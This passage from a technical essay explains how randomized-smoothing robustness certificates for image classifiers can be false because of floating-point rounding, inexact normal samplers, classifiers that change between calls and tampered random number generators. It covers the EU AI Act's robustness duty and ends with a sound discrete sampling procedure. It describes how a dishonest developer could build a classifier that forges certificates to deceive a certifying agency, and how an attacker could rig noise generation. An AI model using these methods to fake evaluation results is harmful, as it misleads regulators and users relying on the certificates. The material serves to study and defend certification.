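The deception also works only if the agency does not look closely at the classifier. The agency could easily skip that inspection, because randomized smoothing only needs the labels that F returns. A network made of standard layers would not look suspicious from its architecture, but 1000 stored images take up about three million weights, and anyone who displayed those weights as pictures would recognise the test set. Comparing each noisy copy with 1000 images also takes time, which the agency could notice.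 Perfect certified accuracy at radius 3 would stand out too, since Cohen and colleagues certified 22% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 1.0. To avoid this, a careful cheat would store only some of the test images and accept a lower score.

### The robustness duty in the EU AI Act

Voráček and Hein expected the European Union's AI Act, then a proposal, to lead certification agencies to evaluate certified robustness. The Act has since become law, and its official text, in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires high-risk AI systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their lifecycle. Paragraph 5 mentions adversarial examples and requires measures against them "where appropriate", along with measures against other attacks such as tampering with training data.

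A smoothing certificate could serve as evidence of robustness under Article 15 of the EU AI Act, but the article does not require a mathematical proof, name a certification method or set a radius. Paragraph 2 does not specify how to measure robustness and asks the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

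The duty does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometrics and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. The regulation cites delays to technical standards and national authorities. A system on the market before the relevant date does not have to meet the new requirements until its design changes significantly.

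The Omnibus left the wording of Article 15 alone but narrowed its reach in two ways. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product laws already give equivalent protection, so that parts of Articles 9 to 15 need not apply to some products. A system that meets certain conditions under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, will also count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. This seems to include the requirements on adversarial examples, since they appear in the cybersecurity paragraph.

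The scenario also assumes an outside examiner, which many high-risk systems will not have. Under the European Union's regulation, biometric systems are currently the only Annex III systems that outside bodies assess. For AI in regulated products, the law covering that product determines whether an outside body takes part. A company that assesses itself has no outside examiner to deceive, though it could still mislead customers or a regulator who later asks for the evidence.

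### Spoofed certificates

An attacker can also exploit correct certificates. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) presents an attack that alters a picture so that the classifier mislabels it and the certification procedure gives it a large radius. The paper calls the result a "spoofed" certificate. The alterations are large when measured by pixel values, but hard for a person to notice.

Suppose a photograph of a cat has a certified radius of 1. The attacker changes it by a distance of 5, and the smoothed classifier labels the new picture, and everything within distance 2 of it, "dog". The original certificate is true because everything within distance 1 of the photograph has the same label. The new certificate is also true, because it guarantees only that the label "dog" is stable, not that it is correct. The paper notes that the attack does not invalidate the certificates.

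With M, by contrast, the certificate itself is false because the smoothed label changes within the stated radius. A single counterexample there is enough to prove this, but no search around a spoofed picture would find one. M's false certificates come from whoever built the classifier, while a spoofed certificate comes from someone who tampers with the input, possibly without the builder's knowledge. Repairing the arithmetic would stop M but not the spoofing attack.

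Anyone who treats a large radius as a sign that a picture is genuine can therefore be fooled even if every computation is exact. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) warns that a certificate cannot show whether someone has already tampered with the input. The paper suggests that an adversarial example right at the boundary between two labels would probably prompt a closer inspection, because its radius would be about zero. The spoofing attack avoids this by moving the picture deep into the region of the wrong label.

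## What the proof assumes and floating-point arithmetic does not supply

A smoothing certificate depends on two inferences. The first estimates how often the base classifier F returns the winning label around an image x, based on the labels F gives a sample of noisy copies. This estimate requires that the bits used to generate the noise be random, that the noisy copies be independent, and that F not change between calls. The second uses the theorem to infer from this estimate how F behaves around every other image within the certified radius, without running F there. It requires that the noise be normally distributed and that the noisy copies of nearby images overlap. Ordinary software does not fully meet several of these requirements, but the certificates of F_a and M are false because the overlap is missing.

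### Noisy copies of neighbouring images must overlap

In exact arithmetic, every noisy copy of x is also a possible noisy copy of its neighbour x′, and the probabilities are similar if the images are close. The similarity depends on the distance between the images relative to σ, not on the number of pixels. At a distance of 0.31σ, the distributions of noisy copies of x and x′ share 88% of their probability.

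Voráček and Hein measured how much overlap remains in floating-point arithmetic. They added noise with σ = 1 to a single pixel intensity a, then searched the intensities within 2/255 of a for the one that could reproduce the fewest of the noisy values. An intensity b can reproduce the value a ⊕ ε₁ if b ⊕ ε₂ = a ⊕ ε₁ for some number ε₂. For values of a from 5/255 upward, they found an intensity b that could reproduce fewer than 99% of the noisy values, and for most values of a the share was even smaller.

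The values are missing because some noise leaves the last binary digit of an intensity unchanged. In double precision, that digit is 0 for 210/255 and 1 for 212/255. Noise between −1 and −1.82, which makes up about 12% of all draws, changes neither digit. Adding this noise to 210/255 gives values with a 0 in that place, and no noise added to 212/255 can produce any of those values. The intensity 211/255 would not work in place of 212/255, because its last digit is 0, the same as that of 210/255.

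A loss of 1% would hardly matter for one number, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3072 of them, each with its own noise. Suppose that at least half of the values in an image are 5/255 or brighter, and change each of these 1536 values to its least compatible neighbour. A noisy copy of the original could have come from the changed image only if it passes at every changed position. With 100 changed positions, the probability of this is at most 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. With all 1536, it is at most

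0.99¹⁵³⁶ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁷,

or 2 in 10 million. The changed image is at most (2/255) × √1536 ≈ 0.31 from the original, less than a tenth of the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify at σ = 1. If a program draws 100,000 noisy copies of the original, the chance that even one of them could be a noisy copy of the changed image is about 2%. The sample therefore carries almost no information about F's behaviour around the changed image.

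This breaks the Neyman–Pearson step of the proof, in which the opponent reaches the required share p by giving label A to the points with the lowest ratio of shifted to clean density. For exact Gaussians the ratio is never zero, so each point labelled A adds something to A's share around x′. In floating-point arithmetic the ratio is zero for every noisy copy of x that cannot arise from x′, so the opponent can label all of these A without adding to that share. They make up at least 99.99998% of the clean cloud, while 100,000 unanimous samples only establish that p is at least 99.993%. The opponent can therefore meet the requirement without giving label A to any noisy copy of x′. The theorem gives a lower bound of 99.98% on the share of those copies labelled A, but the correct lower bound is zero.

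The classifier G from the CIFAR-10 construction can serve as this opponent if it stores the changed image a′ and returns 1 only for inputs that could be noisy copies of a′. With probability of about 98% or more, it returns 0 on all 100,000 noisy samples around the original image a, and the standard procedure certifies label 0 with a radius of 3.81. Around a′, which is only 0.31 away from a, it returns 1 almost every time.

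Drawing more samples does not make the argument valid. It would take about 35 million unanimous samples to rule out a classifier that gives label A only to noisy copies that x′ cannot produce. Even if all noisy copies of x were certain to have label A, F could still give another label to everything that x cannot produce, as G did in the experiment with 512 altered values.

The figure of 2 in 10 million applies to a neighbour chosen value by value to make the overlap small, and it concerns only which pictures are possible. Nearly every noisy copy of x has a counterpart around x′ that differs from it only in the last digits of its numbers. If a classifier gives such counterparts the same label, the small overlap does not affect it. But the theorem assumes nothing about how F treats the last digits. It is supposed to hold for every F, and for an arbitrary F the labels around x provide almost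 no information about the labels around a neighbour chosen this way.

### The noise must be exactly normal

A computer starts with random bits, and a sampler has to turn them into normal values. Two common methods do this in different ways. The Box–Muller method takes two numbers u₀ and u₁, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and returns two normal values. Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026), in *One RNG to Rule Them All*, a study of randomness in machine-learning software, give the formula:

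z₀ = √(−2 ln u₀) · cos(2πu₁) and z₁ = √(−2 ln u₀) · sin(2πu₁).

The pair (z₀, z₁) is a point in the plane. Its direction from the centre depends on u₁, and its distance from the centre on u₀. Smaller values of u₀ give larger distances, and with real numbers there is no limit. If u₀ comes from 32 random bits, however, its smallest positive value is 2⁻³², and no noise value can exceed

√(−2 ln 2⁻³²) ≈ 6.66

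standard deviations. The next value of u₀ gives a distance of 6.56, and no point can lie between the two circles. The same logarithm limits other samplers. In *Random Variate Generation with Formal Guarantees*, Saad and Lee (2025) describe a routine for the exponential distribution, which has no upper limit in theory. With 32-bit random numbers, the routine never returns more than 22.18. The Box–Muller limit is the square root of twice that number.

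The Ziggurat method avoids most of the logarithms. It covers half of the bell curve with a stack of horizontal strips of equal area. A few random bits select a strip, another bit selects the sign, and the remaining bits select a position along the strip. If the position is certain to lie under the curve, the sampler returns it. Otherwise, it checks further, and a separate routine handles the tail. The position is an integer multiplied by the strip's width, so each strip has its own grid of possible values. The computer also rounds the product.

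A missing tail is a small error on its own. A true normal variable goes beyond 6.66 standard deviations about 3 times in 100 billion draws, so fewer than one noisy CIFAR-10 image in 10 million would contain such a value. Cruder methods lose more of the tail. The lecture notes *Monte Carlo* describe an old shortcut that adds twelve random numbers between 0 and 1 and subtracts six, so the result can never exceed 6. According to the same notes, the tails from Box–Muller differ markedly from the true ones when the random numbers come from a linear congruential generator, which computes each number by multiplying the previous one, adding a constant and taking a remainder.

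Samplers can also be wrong in the middle of the distribution. *Design Flaws in the Implementation of the Ziggurat and Monty Python methods*, from 2006, compares one Ziggurat program's probabilities with the correct ones. In the worst of the listed intervals, between 2.144 and 2.166, the probability was too high by 0.06% of its value. This error is tiny, and such bugs can be fixed. A harder problem is that a sampler's total error is usually unknown. Saad and Lee observe that software libraries take their methods from a theory of exact real numbers, and that the distribution a finished sampler produces is generally intractable to compute. Typical routines for generating a random number between 0 and 1 can return at most 7% of the floating-point numbers in that interval, and some return less than a millionth of a percent. Saad and Lee found about 90 user reports of sampler problems in three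 widely used Python libraries, almost all related to numerical error.

The standard procedure therefore violates the premise of exactly normal noise, but Voráček and Hein note that this does not cause their counterexample. Even if a perfect sampler drew an exact normal value and rounded it once to the nearest floating-point number, F_a would still return 1 on practically every noisy copy of a, because Reiser and Knuth's shorter identity holds for almost any noise value, however it was generated. Saad and Lee propose a method that draws from an exactly specified floating-point distribution. Using it would remove the uncertainty about the sampler, but the program would still have to add the noise to the image and round the sum.

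Voráček and Hein do not give an example that exploits a normal sampler, and they expect sampler errors to be harder to exploit than errors in the addition. They still count the sampler as a loophole, partly because Mironov's attack on differential privacy exploited a flawed Laplace sampler. Their caution seems justified because, although no one has shown that sampler errors alone produce a false certificate, no one can rule this out without a bound on the error.

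### The classifier must not change between calls

The confidence bound assumes that the calls to F are independent trials with the same success probability p. F may be random, but each call must make new random choices, and its outcome must not depend on earlier inputs or outputs. Otherwise there is no single smoothed classifier for the certificate to describe.

Voráček and Hein's function that switches from 0 to 1 after a million calls violates this premise. With the usual settings, the standard procedure makes 100,100 calls per image, so it would certify nine images before the switch, each with label 0 and the maximum radius of 3.81σ. After the switch, F would return 1 for all nine, even though the images had not changed. This would happen even on an ideal computer, because it doesn't depend on rounding. The same problem could arise less obviously if a system keeps learning while people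 use it, or if the deployed program computes a different function from the certified one. The procedure cannot detect these problems because it uses only the labels.

The noisy copies within a single certificate must also be independent of one another, though they need not be independent between images. Voráček and Hein point out that a program can draw 100,000 noise samples once and use them for every image in a test set. Each certificate still fails with probability at most α, but the failures are no longer independent, so one unlucky batch could invalidate many certificates at once.

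Reusing the noise is safe only if F does not depend on it. A dishonest developer who knew the noise in advance could write a function that returns label A on the 100,000 pictures the program will test and label B on everything else. The certificate would have the maximum radius for label A, although the true share of A would be practically zero.

### The random bits must be random

Someone can know the noise in advance because most software does not use true random bits. It uses a pseudo-random number generator, which starts from a number called the seed and computes everything else by a fixed rule, so anyone who knows both can reproduce the entire sequence. Prabhu and colleagues found that machine-learning libraries choose seeds in very different ways. PyTorch usually takes its seed from the operating system, which collects physical randomness such as the timing of keystrokes. JAX requires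 the user to supply a seed, and Keras uses a fixed piece of text by default.

Strictly speaking, the failure probability α has no meaning when the seed determines the computation's result. In practice, users assume the generator's output is close enough to random for the calculation to hold. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) tests what happens when an attacker makes that assumption false.

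Their attacker alters the random number generator but not the network, the images or the certification program. The attacker could do this through a tampered software library or a cloud service that supplies the random numbers. They admit that this is a strong assumption but cite a precedent. The US National Security Agency placed a backdoor in a generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, which the security company RSA made the default in one of its cryptography libraries.

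In the experiment, the altered generator still produced plausible integers, but NumPy's sampler turned them into noise that was no longer normally distributed. The noise was lopsided in one version and too concentrated around zero in another. To see why concentrated noise inflates the radius, suppose the nearest decision boundary is flat and lies at distance d from the image. With the correct noise, the share of copies on the right side is Φ(d/σ), and the formula σΦ⁻¹(p) returns d. If the actual spread of the noise is only σ/2, the share rises to Φ(2d/σ). The program still multiplies by σ, so it returns 2d, twice the true distance. Lopsided noise inflates the radius because the copies rarely reach a boundary on the side that gets less noise.

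Dahiya and colleagues certified 500 CIFAR-10 images with a network from Cohen and colleagues, using σ = 0.25 and 10,000 noisy copies per image. When an image got the same label with an altered generator as with the unaltered one, they compared the two certified radii. They also ran a suite of 15 tests from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on the random bits. NIST expects a good generator to pass at least 980 out of 1000 runs of a test. The table includes the results of the frequency test, which checks whether zeros and ones are equally common.

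| Altered noise | Largest overstatement of the radius | Images with radius more than doubled | Frequency tests passed, out of 1000, with a million bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided, strongest setting | 81 times | 18% | 0 |
| Lopsided, weakest setting | 18 times | 5% | 299 |
| Concentrated, strongest setting | 41 times | 16% | 0 |
| Concentrated, weakest setting | 6 times | 4% | 309 |

The factor of 81 is the maximum over all images. With 10,000 samples at σ = 0.25, no computed radius can exceed about 0.80, so the correct radius for the image with this increase was below 0.01. The share of images with a doubled radius is a better guide to the damage. The alteration can also shrink the radius, as it did for 24% of the images in the strongest lopsided setting. An attacker might want a smaller radius to make a user waste computing time or distrust a correct label.

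The claim that NIST's tests miss the attack also needs qualifying, because all the altered generators failed the frequency test and two others when each run used a million bits. But NIST's recommended minimum for these three tests is 100 bits, and a user who kept to that minimum would have noticed nothing. The two weakest settings in the table became detectable only above 100,000 bits, which is still a small amount of data, since the noise for a single CIFAR-10 image uses about 200,000 bits at 64 bits per value. The setting that overstated a radius 81 times is not one of these two, which were the hardest to detect.

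Testing the finished noise works better in some cases. A standard normality test on 5,000 noise values detected all the lopsided settings and every concentrated setting except the weakest. Dahiya and colleagues want official standards to include such tests, with larger samples. Prabhu and colleagues report that, to their knowledge, none of the machine-learning frameworks they studied puts its random number generator through a full set of statistical tests.

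A generator can pass statistical tests without being cryptographically secure. It is cryptographically secure if no program running in a reasonable time can distinguish its output from true random bits with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. Dahiya and colleagues describe PCG64, NumPy's default generator, as cryptographically secure because it passed the NIST tests, but Prabhu and colleagues state that none of NumPy's generators is cryptographically secure.

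Voráček and Hein recommend a secure generator for smoothing. For a fixed image and classifier, a certification run could serve as a test of the kind in the definition, because it is a program that takes in bits, counts labels, and may return a radius that is too large. If this happened noticeably more often with the generator than with true random bits, the run could be used to distinguish the two, which the definition rules out. A secure generator therefore keeps the failure probability practically at α, as long as the seed stays secret and neither the image nor F depends on it.

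The guarantee covers only the bits. The sampler can still turn perfect bits into noise that is not normally distributed, and the computer still rounds when it adds the noise to the image. Prabhu and colleagues provide some evidence from differential privacy, where they ran an auditing tool on the Gaussian noise from Opacus, a privacy library, with and without a secure generator. Without protection against floating-point attacks, the tool reported privacy violations in 59 of 60 runs with the secure generator and in all 60 without it. With the protection on, the counts fell to 36 and 32 respectively, so the choice of generator made almost no difference to the floating-point problem.

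Using a secure generator also takes some effort. According to Prabhu and colleagues, the only one PyTorch supports is torchcsprng, an add-on library that has had no updates since 2021 and needs modification to work with newer PyTorch versions. In their experiments, Voráček and Hein assume that PyTorch's built-in random integers are independent.

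## Repairs that reduce the error without restoring the guarantee

### Subtracting a safety margin

Rounding errors are usually tiny, so the obvious repair is to subtract a small constant from every certified radius. Jin and colleagues measured how far rounding can inflate a radius, using linear classifiers. A linear classifier chooses between two labels by the sign of w·x + b, where w is a list of weights, one for each number in the input, and b is a constant. It needs no smoothing, because the distance from x to its decision boundary is exactly

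R = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

A computer rounds at almost every step of this formula, so the radius it returns can be slightly too large. To exploit this, Jin and colleagues moved x straight towards the boundary by the computed radius, then tried many variants of the move that differed only in the last digits. They attacked 10,000 random classifiers for each input size up to 100 numbers. As the inputs grew, the success rate rose to about 50% and stayed there, because rounding makes the radius too large only about half the time. This rate is based on the computed length of each move, which is also rounded, so the true length of some moves may exceed the radius. When they required a guaranteed upper bound on the length to lie within the radius, the success rate fell to about 5%.

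The attack also worked on linear classifiers trained to tell two handwritten digits apart. It succeeded against 44 of 45 classifiers under the lenient rule, on up to 23% of the test images, and against 11 under the strict rule, on at most 0.16%. In one case the certified radius was 333.6087764918925 and the computed length of the attack was 333.6087764918924.

Subtracting 10⁻⁹ from the radius would have stopped an attack like that one, but the size of the error depends on how many numbers the program adds and how large they are. Jin and colleagues set every weight to 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ and set b and every input value to 3.3 × 10⁹. With up to 1000 input values, the error in the radius reached about 10³. A margin proportional to the radius would cover this case, because the radius is then about 3 × 10¹⁶, but it fails when w·x and b nearly cancel. Suppose a computer keeps three significant decimal digits,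 w·x is 0.8255 and b is −0.825. The computer rounds w·x to 0.826 and gets a sum of 0.001 instead of 0.0005, which doubles the computed radius.

Smoothing would need a much larger margin. The classifier G_a received a certified radius of 3.81 at σ = 1, but random changes of length 0.089 flipped its smoothed label. A constant margin would have to be at least 3.72 to correct this certificate, and no other classifier could then have a certified radius above 0.09 at these settings.

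### Computing the radius with intervals

Jin and colleagues propose rounded interval arithmetic instead of a constant. The program replaces every number with a lower and an upper bound, so with three decimal digits, ⅓ becomes [0.333, 0.334]. To add [a₁, a₂] and [b₁, b₂], it rounds a₁ + b₁ down and a₂ + b₂ up. To subtract, it takes a₁ − b₂ as the lower end and a₂ − b₁ as the upper end, and to multiply, it takes the smallest and largest of the four products of the endpoints. The exact result always lies inside the interval, however many steps the calculation has. In the cancellation example, w·x becomes [0.825, 0.826] and the sum becomes [0, 0.001], so the program would certify a radius of 0.

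Theorem 1 of Jin and colleagues gives a general repair based on interval arithmetic. It applies if a certification mechanism R(f, x) is sound in real arithmetic and a program can compute R as a chain of operations that each have a sound interval version. Running the interval versions from [x, x] and [f(x), f(x)] gives an interval for the radius, and the lower end of that interval is a sound radius in floating-point arithmetic. When Jin and colleagues applied this repair to the random linear classifiers, their attack's success rate dropped to 0% for every input size, under both rules. They demonstrated the repair only for linear classifiers.

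A smoothing program could treat its own formula, σΦ⁻¹(p), in the same way. Another option is a numerical search that can only underestimate the radius. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses one for inputs that combine an image with text, where the radius has no simple formula. The search starts with a range that contains the largest valid radius, tests the midpoint and keeps the half that contains that radius. After enough halvings it returns the lower end of the range, so stopping early can't make the radius too large. If the starting range is 0.1 to 10, the result is within 10⁻⁶ of the correct radius after 24 halvings.

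For ordinary smoothing, however, the formula contributes very little error. The radius is most sensitive to p when p is close to 1. At p = 0.99993, the value for 100,000 unanimous samples, the slope of Φ⁻¹ is about 3600, so an error in p changes the radius by about 3600σ times that error. Rounding p in double precision changes it by at most 6 × 10⁻¹⁷, which shifts the radius by about 2 × 10⁻¹³σ. In single precision, p changes by at most 3 × 10⁻⁸ and the radius by about 10⁻⁴σ, which at σ = 1 is still far less than one intensity level (0.004).

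More samples push p closer to 1 and make the formula more sensitive to errors in p. With a million unanimous samples, the slope is about 32,000 and the single-precision error in the radius grows to about 10⁻³. With more than about 230 million, single precision would round p to exactly 1, and the program would return an infinite radius. Rounding p down, as interval arithmetic does, prevents this.

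None of this corrects the false certificate for F_a. The input to the formula is a count, 100,000 out of 100,000, which the computer already stores exactly. Interval arithmetic would return a slightly smaller radius that still rounds to 1.26, and the counterexample at distance 0.82 would still lie inside it. Theorem 1 does not apply because the smoothing formula is sound in real arithmetic only when the labels are counted under exact Gaussian noise. More careful arithmetic after sampling cannot change which noisy copies F_a classified.

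*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports a similar gap in another kind of certification. The certifier computes with exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors, but the networks it certifies run in single precision. Murray found false certificates for all three networks tested. When the networks were trained normally, the false certificates appeared only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. When Murray altered the networks to magnify rounding errors, some ordinary test images received false certificates at the standard radii of 0.141 to 0.3.

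### Treating rounding as an attacker

A more thorough repair has to deal with the noisy copies themselves. Voráček and Hein suggest assuming that an attacker controls the rounding errors. Let B be the set of all errors that rounding could cause when the program adds noise to the image. To certify class 1, the program would estimate

E[ min F(x + ε + ε₂) ], with the minimum taken over all ε₂ in B,

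where E is the average over the noise ε. A noisy copy counts towards class 1 only if F returns 1 for that copy and for every other picture that differs from it by a possible rounding error. The resulting share can't be larger than the share under exact noise, so the theorem applies.

This would correct the certificate for F_a. F_a returns 1 for every number from about 0.32 upward, but below that, numbers labeled 0 lie right beside numbers labeled 1. So only noisy copies above 0.32 would count, about 84% of those drawn around 210/255 at σ = 0.5. The radius could not exceed 0.5, too small to reach the counterexample at 0.

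For a neural network, the minimum is hard to compute. If rounding could leave each value of a CIFAR-10 image unchanged or move it up or down by one step, a single noisy copy would have 3³⁰⁷² versions, more than 10¹⁴⁰⁰. The program can't run F on all of them, so it has to prove that F gives them all the same label, and it has to do this for each of the 100,000 noisy copies.

Suppose F returns 1 when the output f of a network exceeds ½. One way to obtain the proof is to bound the network's Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast f can change. The usual bound is the product of the largest amplifications that the layers can cause. Voráček and Hein put this product at about 10³⁰ to 10¹³⁰ for the deep networks used in smoothing, which have 50 layers for ImageNet and 110 for CIFAR-10. Even a factor of 2 per layer gives about 10³³ over 110 layers. The true constant may be far smaller, since no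 input is likely to meet the worst case in every layer, but the program can prove only the larger bound. If f ranges from 0 to 1 and rounding errors are around 10⁻⁸, this bound would have to be below about 5 × 10⁷ to prove anything.

Another way is to pass a range of possible values through the network, layer by layer, and check that the final range lies on one side of ½. Either method requires access to the network's internals, which smoothing otherwise does not need. Training a network to have a small Lipschitz constant would help, but would not account for rounding inside the network. As Murray points out, a network running in floating-point arithmetic has no Lipschitz constant, because rounding can change its output by a fixed amount no matter how close two inputs are.

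### Rounding the noisy image to a coarse grid

The program can avoid these proofs by removing the last digits of the noisy image before passing the image to the network. Voráček and Hein consider replacing the base classifier F with F∘g, where g rounds each noisy value to a grid with steps of about 10⁻² and F labels the result. F_a and M could then no longer be used to identify the starting point from the fine digits. Mironov's remedy for differential privacy also rounds the noisy result to a shared grid.

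Rounding in the addition can still matter when a noisy value lies almost exactly halfway between two grid points. An error of 10⁻⁸ can then push it to the wrong one. Since these halfway points are 10⁻² apart, the chance is roughly 10⁻⁸/10⁻² = 10⁻⁶ for each value. A noisy image is safe if none of its values is this close to a halfway point. A CIFAR-10 image has 3072 values and an ImageNet image, at the usual size of 224 × 224 pixels, has 150,528, so the shares of safe copies are

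(1 − 10⁻⁶)³⁰⁷² ≈ 0.997 and (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ ≈ 0.86.

Voráček and Hein print 10⁶ instead of 10⁻⁶ in both formulas, but their results are those for 10⁻⁶.

The program can recognise an unsafe copy by checking how close its values are to the halfway points. It doesn't know which label exact arithmetic would have produced, so it has to count the copy against the class it wants to certify. Even if F labels every ImageNet copy correctly, the estimated share therefore can't exceed about 0.86, and the radius can't exceed

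σΦ⁻¹(0.86) ≈ 1.08σ.

With the 10,000 samples that Voráček and Hein used for ImageNet, the standard procedure can certify radii up to 3.2σ, which is 1.6 at σ = 0.5. The new limit at that σ is 0.54. One of their networks had a certified accuracy of 42% at radius 0.75 under the standard procedure, and all of those certificates would shrink to 0.54 or less. The loss is smaller on CIFAR-10, where the new limit is about 2.7σ, compared with 3.81σ for the standard procedure with 100,000 samples.

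Voráček and Hein call the calculation very rough, and the ImageNet result is sensitive to the assumed error. In single precision, a sum between ½ and 1 can be off by up to 3 × 10⁻⁸ in either direction. If that applied to every value, the chance per value would be 6 × 10⁻⁶. About 98% of CIFAR-10 copies would still be safe, but only 41% of ImageNet copies would be. Since fewer than half would be safe, the program would abstain on every ImageNet image.

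The precision of the addition matters more than any other setting. Repeating the calculation with the same grid gives:

| Precision of the addition | Assumed rounding error | Chance per value | Safe CIFAR-10 copies | Safe ImageNet copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻¹⁴ | practically all | practically all |
| Single | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁶ | 99.7% | 86% |
| Half | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² | 4 in 10¹⁴ | practically none |

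The repair fails in half precision. Widening the grid's steps would make more copies safe, but the steps would have to be wider than about 0.44 to make more than half of the CIFAR-10 copies safe. Each colour channel would then have only two or three brightness levels, and few networks could classify such pictures well.

Developers use smoothing with low-precision networks. In *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023) computed certificates for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks in two 16-bit formats, half precision and bfloat16. Bfloat16 has 7 significand bits, so its rounding errors are about eight times as large as those of half precision. A program can run the network in 16 bits and still add the noise in a finer format, but if it does both in 16 bits, the last row of the table applies.

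Ugare and colleagues allow for differences between the original network and the converted one. If the two disagree on at most a share ζ of the noisy copies, the certified radius becomes σΦ⁻¹(p − ζ). For a 110-layer CIFAR-10 network stored in 8-bit integers, their bound on ζ averaged 0.009, which would reduce the radius for p = 0.9 from 1.28σ to 1.23σ. However, their theorem still assumes exact Gaussian noise.

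In double precision, the sampler is the last obstacle. The calculation with B assumes that the program starts from an exact normal value, but standard samplers have errors of unknown size. These errors can change the shares of the labels even when every value is far from a halfway point. Voráček and Hein therefore do not accept coarse rounding alone as sound. But once the network receives only grid points, the program no longer needs normal values if it can draw each grid point with the correct probability.

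## A sound procedure: drawing the noisy image from an exact discrete distribution

Voráček and Hein keep the idea of rounding the noisy image to a grid, but they draw the rounded image directly, using random integers and a precomputed table of probabilities, instead of adding normal noise in floating-point arithmetic. Their procedure is designed for quantized inputs such as ordinary image files, where each colour value is an integer from 0 to 255. On that scale, a noise level of σ = 0.25 is 63.75 intensity levels.

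### Rounding as part of the base classifier

Let g be the map that takes a real number to the nearest integer between −k and k + 255, for some fixed k. Voráček and Hein put g in front of the network F and treat the combination F∘g as the base classifier. The smoothed classifier then returns the label A that maximises

P(F(g(x + ε)) = A), with ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

The smoothing theorem holds for every base classifier, so it holds for F∘g without any correction for the rounding. The certificate applies to the smoothed version of F∘g, so anyone who deploys the classifier must round the noisy images in the same way.

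This still assumes that the normal draw, the sum and the rounding are all exact. But F receives only t = g(x + ε), a list of integers. Any method that produces the same lists with the same probabilities gives the same label shares, even if it never computes ε or x + ε. The program can therefore replace all three steps with a single draw of t.

Drawing t this way also restores the overlap that floating-point addition destroys. Every integer from −k to k + 255 has a positive probability whatever the original intensity was, so a noisy value never rules out any original intensity.

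### The discretized normal distribution

Voráček and Hein call the distribution of t the discretized normal distribution. For a single colour value x, its probabilities are areas under the normal curve centred on x:

P(t = a) = Φ((a + ½ − x)/σ) − Φ((a − ½ − x)/σ) for −k < a < k + 255,

P(t = −k) = Φ((−k + ½ − x)/σ),

P(t = k + 255) = 1 − Φ((k + 254.5 − x)/σ).

The first line integrates the normal density over the interval of length 1 around a. The other two lines assign all the probability in each tail to the end of the range on that side, because g clips everything beyond the ends.

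With σ = 63.75, the probability that a colour value keeps its original intensity is

Φ(0.5/63.75) − Φ(−0.5/63.75) ≈ 0.0063,

or about one in 160. The probability of landing exactly 64 levels higher, roughly one σ away, is 0.0038.

For their CIFAR-10 accuracy tests, Voráček and Hein set k to 6 × 255 = 1530, so noisy values range from −1530 to 1785. Even at σ = 1, the largest noise level they used, clipping affects at most about one value in a billion, so fewer than one noisy image in 300,000 would contain a clipped value. The choice of k can't make a certificate false, because clipping is part of g and the theorem covers any g. But a very small k could lower accuracy, since the network would receive many clipped values.

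### One table for every intensity

Each of the 256 intensities has its own discretized normal distribution, but the program needs only one table. It draws an offset t′ from the distribution centred on 0, adds it to x and clips the result:

t = max(−k, min(k + 255, x + t′)).

The offsets must cover a wider range than the noisy values, because going from 255 to −k requires an offset of −k − 255. The distribution of t′ therefore uses k + 255 in place of k.

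To prove that this gives the right probabilities, we first consider a value a strictly between the two ends. The sum x + t′ equals a exactly when t′ = a − x. The probability of this offset is the area under the curve centred on 0 between a − x − ½ and a − x + ½. Sliding the curve and the interval together by x doesn't change the area, so it equals the area under the curve centred on x between a − ½ and a + ½, which is P(t = a). At the lower end, clipping turns every offset of −k − x or less into a noisy value of −k. The total probability of these offsets is the area under the curve centred on 0 to the left of −k − x + ½, and the same slide shows that this equals P(t = −k). The upper end works in the same way.

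The proof requires x to be an integer because the intervals around x + t′ line up with those around t′ only when it is. The image and the rounding should also use the same grid. If the input used steps of 1/255 and the rounded image used steps of 1/256, the program would need about 256 times as many probabilities, according to Voráček and Hein.

An implementation must also keep x and t′ as integers until it has added them. The pseudocode that Voráček and Hein print uses multiples of 1/255 instead, and adding those in floating-point arithmetic would bring back the original problem. With three significant decimal digits, 210/255 is 0.824, 37/255 is 0.145 and 173/255 is 0.678. Subtracting 37 levels from 210 should give 173, but

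0.824 ⊖ 0.145 = 0.679.

Subtracting 27/255 (0.106) from 200/255 (0.784) gives 0.678. The last digit would again depend on the starting point, and a classifier could detect the difference. Adding the integers before dividing by 255 gives 0.678 in both cases.

### From random bits to a noisy image

The full procedure differs from the standard one only in how it produces the noisy copies:

1. For each offset i, compute Φ((i + ½)/σ), the probability of an offset of at most i. Multiply it by 2⁶⁴, round down and store the result as a breakpoint. This happens once for each σ.
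2. For each colour value in a noisy copy, draw a random integer u between 0 and 2⁶⁴ − 1, with all values equally likely.
3. If u equals a breakpoint, discard the whole noisy copy. Otherwise, find the first breakpoint above u and use its offset.
4. Add the offsets to the image, clip, and run F on the result.
5. Count the copies with label A, and compute the confidence bound and the radius as before. The total number of copies still includes the discarded ones.

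At σ = 63.75, for example, an offset of 0 corresponds to the values of u between about 0.4969 × 2⁶⁴ and 0.5031 × 2⁶⁴.

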